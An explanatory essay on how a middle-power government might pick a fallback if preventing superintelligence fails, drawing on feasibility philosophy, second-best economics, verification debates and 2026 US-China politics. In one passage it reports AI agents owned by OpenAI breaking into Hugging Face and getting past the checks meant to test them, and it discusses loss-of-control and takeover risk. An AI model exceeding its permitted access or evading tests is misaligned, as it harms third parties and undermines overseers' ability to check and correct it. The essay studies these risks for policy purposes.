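# Choosing a second-best outcome for advanced AI when the preferred one is out of reach

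## What a second-best AI outcome is and who has to choose one

A second-best AI outcome is the best result an actor can still reach when its preferred result is out of reach. The choice is most pressing for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, and *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) calls it hypothetical. But AI companies are preparing for it, and many of the governments, firms and people who would rather they stopped cannot make them.

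The government of a middle power, a state with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer of its own, may conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. It cannot act on that conclusion directly, because the companies that might do so are in the United States and China, outside its laws. Its own banks, hospitals and ministries may also rely on American AI systems and would work worse without them.

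The government in the example is invented, but many real ones are in roughly the same position. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the 20 countries that joined with the EU in September 2026 to call for control of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) as arguably all middle powers. However, they asked for testing and incident reporting, which is much less than the government in the example wants.

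### Outcomes, plans, access and control

An actor's preferred outcome is the one it would choose if it could get everything it hopes for. For the example government, that is a world without superintelligence. Prevention is the policy that aims for this outcome, either by stopping anyone from building superintelligence or by delaying it for a long time.

If prevention fails, some of the outcomes still open to a country are much worse than others. It might have a dependable supply of advanced AI in a world where several states can still check one another. It might have no supply, and a single foreign government might be able to dictate terms to it. Or nobody, foreign or domestic, might be able to correct the AI systems. The country's second-best outcome is the best one it can still achieve. A fallback is its plan in case the preferred outcome fails, and it can prepare one while still campaigning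 for prevention.

The second-best outcome can be very different from the preferred one, not just a weaker version of it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan for middle powers that includes building secure data centres for the leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. A government that wanted no superintelligence would then be housing the hardware for it. The plan's author concedes that alerting middle powers to the arrival of advanced AI could also make it arrive sooner. For the example government that is a serious drawback, because the fallback would reduce whatever chance of prevention remained.

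Plans of this kind try to influence who controls superintelligence and who has access to it, rather than whether anyone builds it. Access means being able to use an AI system, on terms that someone else may be able to withdraw. Control means being able to decide what the system does, who may use it and on what terms.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos 5, and to Fable 5, the version for the general public. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). The order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend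 access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company concluded it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and access began to return on 1 July. By then, around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had already got Mythos back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). A ministry in the example country would have waited longer. The cut-off did limited damage because it lasted less than three weeks and didn't affect Anthropic's other models, but it showed that the fifteen countries had access on terms somebody else controlled.

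It is less clear who had control. Anthropic trains its models and decides what they refuse to do, but it obeyed the government's order. It disagreed publicly, saying the government had shown it only a narrow weakness that other companies' models share. Control can be split, with a developer deciding how a system behaves and a government deciding who may use it. A state that wants "a share of control" therefore has to say which of these powers it means.

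The sole right to make decisions about an AI system does not guarantee that the system does what its owner intends. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI owned and was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that the governments behind the September call cited the break-in as a case of AI getting past the checks meant to test it. A customer that only has access to a system is in a weaker position than its owner, because it depends on the developer's checks and usually cannot run the deeper ones itself. Even a perfect access guarantee would not assure the example government that the system will behave as intended.

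### Two dangers that pull against each other

Fallbacks differ mainly in how they treat two dangers. The first is loss of control, in which no human can correct or stop powerful AI systems. A related term, takeover risk, means the probability that AI systems seize power from humans. The second danger is concentration of power, in which a small group or a single state uses AI to gain lasting dominance over everyone else. This can happen even if the AI works exactly as its owners wish.

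One might hope to reduce both at once. Often the obvious measure against one makes the other worse.

If the leading governments folded all frontier AI work into one jointly supervised project, the race would end. The project would have a long lead, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, and could use it for testing. Takeover risk would plausibly fall. But whoever ran the project would have AI that no one else could match, and outsiders would have to trust its managers, and the governments above them, to stay decent permanently. Forethought calls this a "single point of failure": if the United States became globally dominant and its political system then failed, the failure would be global.

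In the reverse case, strong AI is spread over many states and companies, and none can dictate to the rest. But each knows that a rival may pull ahead while it takes precautions. Forethought, which on the whole wants middle powers to be stronger, says this situation could bring a higher chance of war, races to develop dangerous technology, pressure to hand power to misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from what their makers intended), and more trouble containing weapons such as engineered pathogens, where attack is easier than defence.

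Developers already describe that pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. It also reports that the company put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards. OpenAI proposes keeping the competition and adding shared safety standards. That may be right, though one would expect a company that is doing well in the competition to propose it.

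The conflict is starkest in the last stage of Forethought's plan for middle powers. If the United States is on course for total dominance, the plan has them demand that superintelligence be built to refuse to help any state crush another. This would guard against concentration of power, and the United States would seem to give up little, since it could still grow as rich as it liked. But the protection holds only if the American government cannot get around it by retraining the system, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the data centres. The plan calls this "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI." Middle powers would be relying on a system that no human could correct or stop to protect them from a dominant state. That is loss of control as defined above, even if the system behaved well forever.

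There may be pressure in that direction even without such a bargain. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *AI #197* that a growing number of people oppose handing the future over to AI but expect very strong forces to push for it, even if the superintelligence does what its makers want.

Slowing all developers down while keeping several of them active could in principle avoid this conflict and reduce both dangers. The nonprofit AI Futures Project recommends roughly this in its AI 2040 plan. It would require an agreement between the United States and China, which the example government cannot sign for them. When choosing a fallback, an actor without that option has to accept somewhat more of one danger to get less of the other.

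### Who has to choose, and what each can change

A superpower government has the most options. The US government took two American models off the world market in a single evening, and nobody outside the United States could have given that order. A superpower can also fund AI development, restrict exports and negotiate with its rival as an equal, but it cannot stop the rival alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, relies on this limit when he argues that not building the technology may place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. He has a commercial interest in the question because Anthropic sells AI. His argument is a reason against one side stopping alone, but a much weaker one against both sides stopping together.

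No middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own, but together they can keep meaningful room to choose, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) lists the areas where they still have influence: the supply chain for AI chips, data centres, independent testing of models, neutral verification of agreements between the great powers, and skilled people. (Astralis was already committed to the view that middle powers matter, as it was offering around $10 million in grants for work on them.) PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that goes further, in which a group of such states would admit AI products to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Each state's bargaining power depends on its outside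 option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Forethought can identify only China as an outside option for a state that loses American AI.

An AI company decides what it trains, how fast, and with what safeguards. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether someone is willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view the risk isn't fixed, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it. But a company decides both only for itself. If it stops, it prevents only its own superintelligence and may have little effect on its competitors.

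Employees face the same two questions on a smaller scale. Amodei recalls that, with no easy answers about AI's risks, he once had to ask whether to work in the field at all. Someone already at a lab can leave, refuse particular work, argue for stronger safeguards, or take concerns to a regulator or the press where the law allows it. A single resignation will seldom change whether a company builds a system, but a stubborn engineer on the right team might change how it is built.

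A campaign group has no models, chips or legal powers, and gets results only through the other actors, by changing what voters ask for and what politicians feel safe promising. Naming a fallback in public is especially risky for such a group, because it may well end up with that or less. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2040, told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good even when the audience probably won't listen. That is a sensible rule for an author or a campaigner, but a finance minister with one budget to spend needs a different one.

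Whether an outcome is out of reach therefore depends on who is choosing. OpenAI could decide to pause its own training. An employee who wanted that pause could only argue for it, and the example government could not even argue for it from within the company. No company, middle power or superpower could bring about a worldwide halt alone, but the two superpowers might be able to do it together. A middle power may still be able to make a halt easier to agree on, for instance by offering inspectors whom both sides trust.

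### Why the choice is pressing in late 2026

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. At the end of November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI. That wait makes sense only if the models already help develop their successors. OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Both companies have reasons to make their products sound impressive, but each claim comes with a restriction on the company's own work or a call for one. Forethought expects middle powers to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so a government that doesn't consider a fallback until prevention has visibly failed may have little left to bargain with.

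For the government in the example, the work comes in this order:

1. Judge whether prevention is really out of reach, both for the country alone and for any coalition it could plausibly join.
2. Rank the outcomes that remain, with both dangers in view.
3. Divide effort between prevention and the fallback. Diplomats, money and political goodwill are limited, and some fallbacks make prevention harder.
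4. Choose a plan that fits the political support that actually exists.
5. Act on it while there is still something to trade.

The first step is to judge whether the preferred outcome is still feasible, because a mistake there undermines every later step. A government that gives up on that outcome too early uses its influence to secure a place in a world it might have avoided, while waiting too long leaves it without a place in that world. An election or a treaty can also change what is feasible, and the government then has to judge feasibility again.

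## Judging whether the preferred outcome is really out of reach

An official who tells the example government's ministers that prevention "can't be done" might mean any of four things:

- Prevention is physically impossible. This is false, since no law of nature requires anyone to build superintelligence.
- Prevention would probably fail even if the states that matter made a serious attempt, for instance because a cheat could hide the work.
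- Prevention would work if other people chose differently, and they show little sign of doing so.
- Somebody could bring prevention about, but this government could not.

The right response depends on which of these is true. If an attempt would fail because nobody could detect cheating, the government should fund ways to detect it. If Washington and Beijing are merely unwilling, it should try to persuade them and bargain with them. A country that can't bring about the preferred outcome itself may still be able to help whoever can.

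### Unable or unwilling

Political philosophers treat whether an outcome is out of reach as a question of feasibility. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish hard constraints, which nobody can ever overcome, from soft constraints, which can change. An action that conflicts with a hard constraint is infeasible. Any other action is more feasible the more likely the agent is to succeed if they try, given the soft constraints. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, quotes a shorter test from Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood: "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying".

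Stemplowska takes a "reasonable" chance to mean at least 50%, though she is open to another figure. A government that fears a catastrophe may sensibly pursue an outcome with a far smaller chance, so it needs a separate threshold for deciding which outcomes are worth pursuing.

The condition about trying is there because "won't" doesn't imply "can't". Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, points out that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. He also imagines Bill, who is too selfish to bring himself to take out his rubbish. Bill's selfishness doesn't excuse him, and Estlund thinks it wouldn't excuse anyone even if everyone shared it.

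A planner needs to know both how likely an attempt is and how likely it is to work. Leaving aside treaties that come about by accident, the two multiply:

P(treaty) = P(serious attempt) × P(treaty, given a serious attempt)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the superpowers have a 5% chance of seriously attempting a halt and a 60% chance of succeeding if they do. The overall chance of a successful halt is then 3%, and it would be the same if the two figures were swapped. In the first case, the main obstacle is a lack of will, and diplomats could do some good. The second case calls for engineers who can make a halt enforceable.

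The test gives odd results for large groups. If three billion people all tried to touch their noses next Tuesday, nearly all of them would manage it, so this counts as highly feasible under the test. Stemplowska disagrees, because nobody could let them all know in time. She adds that there must be some conceivable incentive that would move the people involved (with an exception for those who refuse because they think the act wrong), and that they must be in a position to know what to do, or at least to know that someone needs them to do it. A halt that relied on every AI researcher in the world stopping spontaneously would fail the second condition, but a halt agreed between two governments could meet it.

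Another of Estlund's cases shows that what is feasible can depend on whether people can communicate. A patient will die unless one surgeon, Slice, cuts and another, Patch, stitches. Cutting without stitching would make the death agonising. Both surgeons are going golfing whatever the other does, so Slice shouldn't cut, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Stemplowska concludes that if neither can reach the other, saving the patient isn't feasible for them. But if Slice had a means of getting Patch to the table, she would be wrong to go golfing. A superpower that declines to stop developing advanced AI alone is in much the same position as Slice, except that it can contact its rival.

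What people know also changes over time. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, notes that space flight was infeasible given what people knew in the early twentieth century, although the laws of physics always allowed it. When a desirable result is out of reach only because something, such as a vaccine, has not yet been discovered, he sees a reason to fund the research. The same reasoning applies to methods of checking compliance with an AI treaty.

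### A government that could but won't

Judging whether an outcome is out of reach is harder when a government has to predict its own conduct. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). An editor asks him to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is worse than declining and letting someone else do it. The question is whether he should accept, given that he could write the review but would not.

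Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he should not accept. They judge options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them", in a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes. Possibilists say he should, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and he can follow it through.

Both answers have an awkward consequence. Actualism excuses the professor because of his own laziness, and would excuse a lazier man more. Possibilism recommends a step that will lead to the worst result, which may harm other people. That harm is clearer in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), in which a guest could go to an ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but if he goes, he will get drunk and ruin it for everyone. The two views disagree about whether someone deciding now may treat his own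 later free choices as settled facts.

Estlund holds that the professor ought to accept and write but, given that he won't write, arguably ought not to accept. The duty to decline exists only because he is going to break his main duty to accept and write.

Roderick Chisholm described duties of this kind in 1963. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he isn't going, he ought not to tell them that he is. Chisholm used the example to show that the standard formal rules for "ought" turned these harmless statements into a contradiction. The example also matters in practice, because by staying at home the man acquires a new duty without cancelling the one he broke.

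Suppose other states ask the example government to join a treaty limiting AI training and to supply some of the inspectors. It could do both, but its ministers expect that once they have signed, the cabinet will give in to domestic industry and never pay for the inspectors. The other members would then rely on checks that nobody carries out, which is worse than if the country had stayed out and they had found inspectors elsewhere. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* describes cases with this pattern, in which doing the thing well is best, not doing it is second best, doing it badly is worst, and the agent would do it badly.

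A possibilist would advise signing, and an actualist would advise against it. On Chisholm's pattern, a government that isn't going to pay ought at least to prepare a fallback and admit early that it won't pay, so that others can plan. Even if it did both, it would still have a duty to join and pay.

Not every official should get the same advice, though. A civil servant with no vote in cabinet has to accept the cabinet's weakness and plan around it. A prime minister who predicts "we won't pay" is partly announcing a decision, and may also be able to change that outcome, for example by putting the inspectors' budget into law before signing.

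### "It will happen anyway"

The most common argument against trying to prevent superintelligence is that it is coming whatever anyone does. This claim is evidence that prevention is out of reach when it rests on the conduct of people the speaker can't influence. A small state that makes this claim about American companies is probably right, at least about the effect of its own laws.

Saying that an outcome is out of reach is closer to an excuse when the speaker's own choice does much to determine what happens. If the American government won't stop because China won't, and the Chinese government reasons the same way about America, both predictions may be correct, but only because both governments act on them. A simple check is to imagine the speaker acting differently and see whether the forecast changes.

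The check should cover coalitions as well as single states. If one middle power gives up on prevention, that may change nothing, but if twenty give up for the same reason, much of the outside pressure for a treaty would disappear. Their forecast that prevention was out of reach would then look more accurate than it was, because acting on it had made a treaty less likely.

### What earlier attempts at restraint can show

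On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

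The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing on 1 July 1968, was much more modest. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament, while the other members agreed to acquire none and to accept inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

The Baruch Plan's failure shows that a plan can collapse over the order of its steps, even when only one state has the weapon. Some limits were still possible, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed 22 years later. The treaty is decent evidence that a second-best outcome can be worth having, but it is hard to tell how much of the restraint it caused, because superpower security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build bombs. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that non-proliferation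 succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. Because the treaty settled who could have the weapon long after several states had built it, it is a better precedent for shaping access to a technology than for preventing its development.

Human reproductive cloning is closer to a case of successful prevention. After Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued in *Remaking Eden* that market demand made the new reproductive technologies inevitable. Many countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown a cloned baby since, even though Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018. Restraint did not depend on strong inspection in this case, since a clinic could have hidden an attempt far more easily than a state can hide a bomb programme.

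Human cloning shows that people don't always soon build what they can, but it is weak evidence about a technology that great powers badly want. A cloned baby offered little money and no military power, and the many failures in animals put doctors off. Superintelligence promises a great deal of both money and power. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui also broke a related taboo in 2018, when he announced the first gene-edited babies.

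### Whether anyone could check a limit on AI

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues that global limits on AI development are unworkable, mainly because compliance would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count fissile material, yet Iraq, North Korea and Libya still evaded them for periods. AI models are software that anyone can copy in seconds, the methods are public, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather.

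Koonin then argues that states would cheat even if they signed an agreement. As with greenhouse gases, they would comply only while they had little to lose, and AI offers military advantages as well as economic ones. Closed societies could pretend to comply while open ones visibly did. He also expects voters to turn against restraint because it would mean giving up better diagnostics, drugs and harvests.

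The opposing case starts with hardware. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm how they had produced that model, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. The scheme is aimed at very large training runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips, and wouldn't catch someone training a small model on rented machines.

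Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much computing power a dangerous system needs. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a rented cluster, which is far from the most advanced systems. If superintelligence takes enormous clusters, inspectors can look for them. If better methods greatly reduce the computing power it needs, Koonin's argument gets much stronger, and a treaty that works for a few years might stop working.

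The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggling. This is some evidence that analysts can estimate where much of the hardware is without China's cooperation, though some of it gets past controls.

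Better monitoring wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat or the appeal of AI's benefits, and Koonin is more persuasive on those points. But his argument doesn't rule out a joint limit, and neither does Amodei's argument against one side stopping alone. Niall Ferguson, also writing for the Hoover Institution, wants a US-China détente built on AI arms control. Koonin himself supports narrow agreements, for instance on AI-designed pathogens and on attacks on nuclear command systems.

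### The political signals of 2026

Whether the superpowers will make a serious attempt depends on political will, and in 2026 the signals conflicted. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covers the September summit in Washington, after which Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he rejected such calls days later. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that by 20 November he was telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. A planner shouldn't put much weight on any one of these remarks.

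Working arrangements deserve more weight. The September summit produced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which takes its name from the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two sides were discussing guardrails even while Trump publicly rejected them. However, as The Tribune pointed out, it is still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The Cold War hotline of 1963 worked partly because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

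At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi also reached an understanding that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in a television interview, where he also said American labs needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding restricts one use of AI and does not limit the pace of development, so it is very weak evidence that a slowdown is coming.

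Other news from Shenzhen was worse for a slowdown. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. On the day of the summit, a new American rule took effect that was meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips in third countries. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

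In the United States, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, which shows that they will accept some oversight as long as they can withdraw from it. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the pauses by some companies are better evidence that people inside the industry want a slower pace, though employees can't commit their employers, let alone China, to slowing down.

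The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but she is only one member, and Trump can still veto bills. Guo also thinks the result leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises abroad. The election may therefore have improved the chances of an American law while making a deal with China harder.

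Relations between the US and Chinese governments are at least good enough for talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their militaries held meetings in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters. China also extended its pause on some mineral export curbs, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

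This evidence suggests that the two superpowers could negotiate a slowdown but probably won't in the next year. A lasting halt is even less likely, because the same agreement would have to survive several changes of leadership.

### Putting the judgement in writing

A judgement like this can go out of date within months, and the officials who made it will be tempted to defend it. The example government can guard against both problems by writing down four things before it chooses a fallback.

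1. **What counts as out of reach.** The definition needs a probability, a deadline and an assumption about effort. For example, the government might treat a binding US-China limit as out of reach if its advisers put the chance of one by the end of 2028 below 5%, even with the country and its partners campaigning for it.
2. **A review date.** June 2027 would be reasonable. By then the new Congress will have sat for several months, and the US-China tariff truce, which runs to 10 January, will have lapsed or continued.
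3. **Events that reopen the question sooner.** These could include a written US-China text on AI development, a successful trial of chip inspection, a serious AI accident or a change of leader in either country. The list should also have events that count against prevention, such as a frontier model that someone trained without a large cluster.
4. **How to undo the fallback.** Where two plans are about equally good, the government should take the one it can leave. It can let a two-year contract for AI services lapse, but it can't take back technical secrets it has shared.

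Some preparations are useful whether or not prevention succeeds. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build the capacity to regulate AI before they decide how strictly to regulate it. They propose reporting rules for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, testing models before release and sharing information securely with allies. The staff who do this work could also help verify a treaty or check a model that the government depends on. But Winter and Bullock assume that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and they want to avoid burdening companies in the short term, so a government that wants to prevent superintelligence may find their proposals too mild.

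A government may also have to accept worse terms to keep a way out. An AI company may offer better terms for a ten-year commitment than for a two-year one, so the government has to decide how much being able to leave sooner is worth.

A government is probably giving up too early if its officials say "impossible" but can't say which of the four meanings they mean, or if nobody has estimated how likely a serious attempt is to succeed. It should also worry if its forecasts come mainly from companies that would profit from the fallback, or if it has stopped sending people to ongoing talks.

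A country may be waiting too long if the review date passes without a review, or if a listed event happens and officials explain why it doesn't count. Other signs are that partners start to sign their own access deals and that each offer the country receives is worse than the last. Winter and Bullock warn that governments that wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable before they start building capacity will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

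## Ranking the outcomes that remain

Economists have known since the 1950s that when the preferred outcome is unavailable, choosing the option that most resembles it can turn out badly. If the example government judges that it can't prevent superintelligence for now, it may start by choosing this way, looking for whatever is closest to a world without superintelligence, such as a pause by at least one company or a limit on at least the largest training runs.

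### Why the nearest thing to the ideal may not be the next best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best", about economies that can't meet all the "Paretian" conditions for efficiency. An economy is efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Lipsey and Lancaster argued that if something blocks one condition, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable" (quoted in Wiens 2019, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*). Meeting as many of the conditions as possible is therefore not generally a good rule for a flawed economy.

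The proof covers any problem of getting the most of something within a limit. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the welfare that people get from n goods, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe what the economy can produce. At the best point, every good i satisfies this condition when compared with a reference good n:

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

Here Fᵢ is the extra welfare from slightly more of good i, and Gᵢ is the productive capacity that the extra amount uses. The rate at which people would swap two goods then equals the rate at which the economy can turn one into the other.

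Suppose a monopoly holds the first ratio at the wrong level, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. Solving the problem again with this constraint adds a correction factor to the conditions for all the other goods too. The factor depends on how the goods affect one another. It usually isn't 1, and then the old rule for those goods is wrong, even though it can still be followed.

Lancaster's illustration had three industries: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody could change, and a monopoly that the government regulated. Under the textbook rule, the regulator would set the price equal to the cost of one more unit, but with the other monopoly in place the best price was generally higher than that. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, reports that Lancaster wrote his part so fast that mathematical slips got into print. A corrected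 version appeared in 1973.

The effect can be large even in a simple market. Let demand be P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes pollution that does 40 of harm to the neighbours, which nobody pays for. Buyers value Q units at 100Q − Q²/2. Subtracting 60Q for production and pollution leaves a net welfare of 40Q − Q²/2, which reaches its maximum of 800 at 40 units.

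This market has two faults, untaxed pollution and a single seller. The monopolist's revenue is (100 − Q)Q, so one more unit adds 100 − 2Q. It expands output until that equals its cost of 20, at 40 units. This happens to be the best output, because the monopolist holds back just enough supply to cancel the overproduction that untaxed pollution would otherwise cause.

If the government breaks up the monopoly and does nothing else, competition pushes the price down to 20 and output up to 80. Welfare is then 40 × 80 − 80²/2 = 0, so removing this one fault eliminates the whole gain.

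| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| No pollution tax | 40 units, welfare 800 | 80 units, welfare 0 |
| Tax of 40 a unit | 20 units, welfare 600 | 40 units, welfare 800 |

The tax doesn't count as a loss because it only moves money from one party to another. Taxing the monopolist alone also makes things worse, because it then produces too little. The textbook section *Market Structure and Externalities* explains more generally that a tax equal to the harm gives the best result in a competitive market but not in other kinds of market.

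Political philosophers applied the idea outside economics. Goodin (1995), in *Political Ideals and Political Practice*, imagines a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If none is available, the buyer may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford shares two of the ideal car's three features. On Avishai Margalit's account of Catholic teaching, a woman's ideal life is that of a nun, but the second best is to become a mother rather than a nun who is lax about celibacy. Räikkä (2014), in *How to Find the Second-Best Option?*, quotes Margalit's advice to stop and ask, when an ideal is blocked, whether getting closer to it is really an improvement.

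The term "second best" can mislead. Wiens (2015) explains in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that it means the best option still attainable, which might rank 47th among all imaginable options.

Goodin concedes that the problem arises mostly when people describe their options by surface features, like the colour of a car. A government does this if it compares AI outcomes by counting the laboratories or checking whether there is a treaty. It should ask why it wanted several laboratories or a treaty, which was presumably to ensure that somebody can correct mistakes and nobody can dominate everyone else.

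Wiens goes further and argues that the deeper values can interact as well. In his model, the worth of a society is its freedom times its equality times its security, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A society that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is then worth 0.081, and one that scores 0.5 on all three is worth 0.125. Adding the scores instead would rank the lopsided society higher, at 1.9 to 1.5. Wiens doesn't claim that multiplying is the right method. But a minister who thinks that prosperity is worth little to people without any freedom is already closer to multiplying than to adding.

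### Two pauses that could backfire

A pause that binds only the most careful AI developer resembles the broken-up monopoly. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers are racing. If the careful one gets to superintelligence first, the chance of losing control of it is 10%, and if the careless one does, it is 30%. The careful developer has a 70% chance of being first. The overall risk is:

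0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%

The careful developer now pauses alone and uses the time to halve its own risk to 5%. But the pause also cuts its chance of being first to 30%, so the overall risk rises to 22.5%.

The same pause would have been a good idea if the company had had a longer lead. If it could stop for some months and still have a 70% chance of being first, the overall risk would fall to 12.5%. On these figures, the pause helps as long as that chance stays above 56%. It also helps if it leads the rival to pause too. The company can't know this beforehand, but it can find out by asking. So a campaigner who wants one company to stop needs to estimate that company's lead and how its rivals would respond.

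The other case is a limit on training that leaves chip production alone. Developers would keep accumulating computing power that they weren't allowed to use for training, and they could use all of it once the limit ended. Researchers call this a compute overhang. If the stock of chips doubles every year, a three-year limit would end with eight times as many chips as at the start. The largest training runs, which might otherwise have doubled in size each year, could then grow eightfold in one step. Developers would have the same hardware as they would have had without the limit, but nobody would have studied the models in between.

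That is the worst case, because a limit on training would make new chips less profitable. Companies would probably buy fewer of them, though they would still need many to run existing models. If the stock grew by 40% a year instead of doubling, it would be less than three times as large after three years. The pause would also have given safety researchers three more years, and the world three years without the more powerful systems. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much the researchers could learn without those systems to study. Any plan for a slowdown, including AI 2040, therefore needs to address what happens to the chips.

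### When a partial measure is still worth taking

Neither case shows that partial measures usually fail. In the market above, the result depended on how harmful the pollution was. If each unit did 10 of harm instead of 40, breaking up the monopoly would raise welfare from 2,000 to 2,400. The breakup improves welfare whenever the harm is below 20 a unit, so nobody can know whether it would help without measuring the harm.

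In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra complain that philosophers have used the theorem to dismiss every attempt to get close to an ideal. Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that the remaining conditions need not hold at the new optimum, not that they must fail. The proof also requires smooth functions, so it can't apply directly to a choice such as the colour of a car. When each condition contributes separately to the goal, so that the total is a sum, the conditions that can still be met remain worth meeting. A critical note, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the result is about ratios between things that trade off, and so proves little about whether to approach ideals in general.

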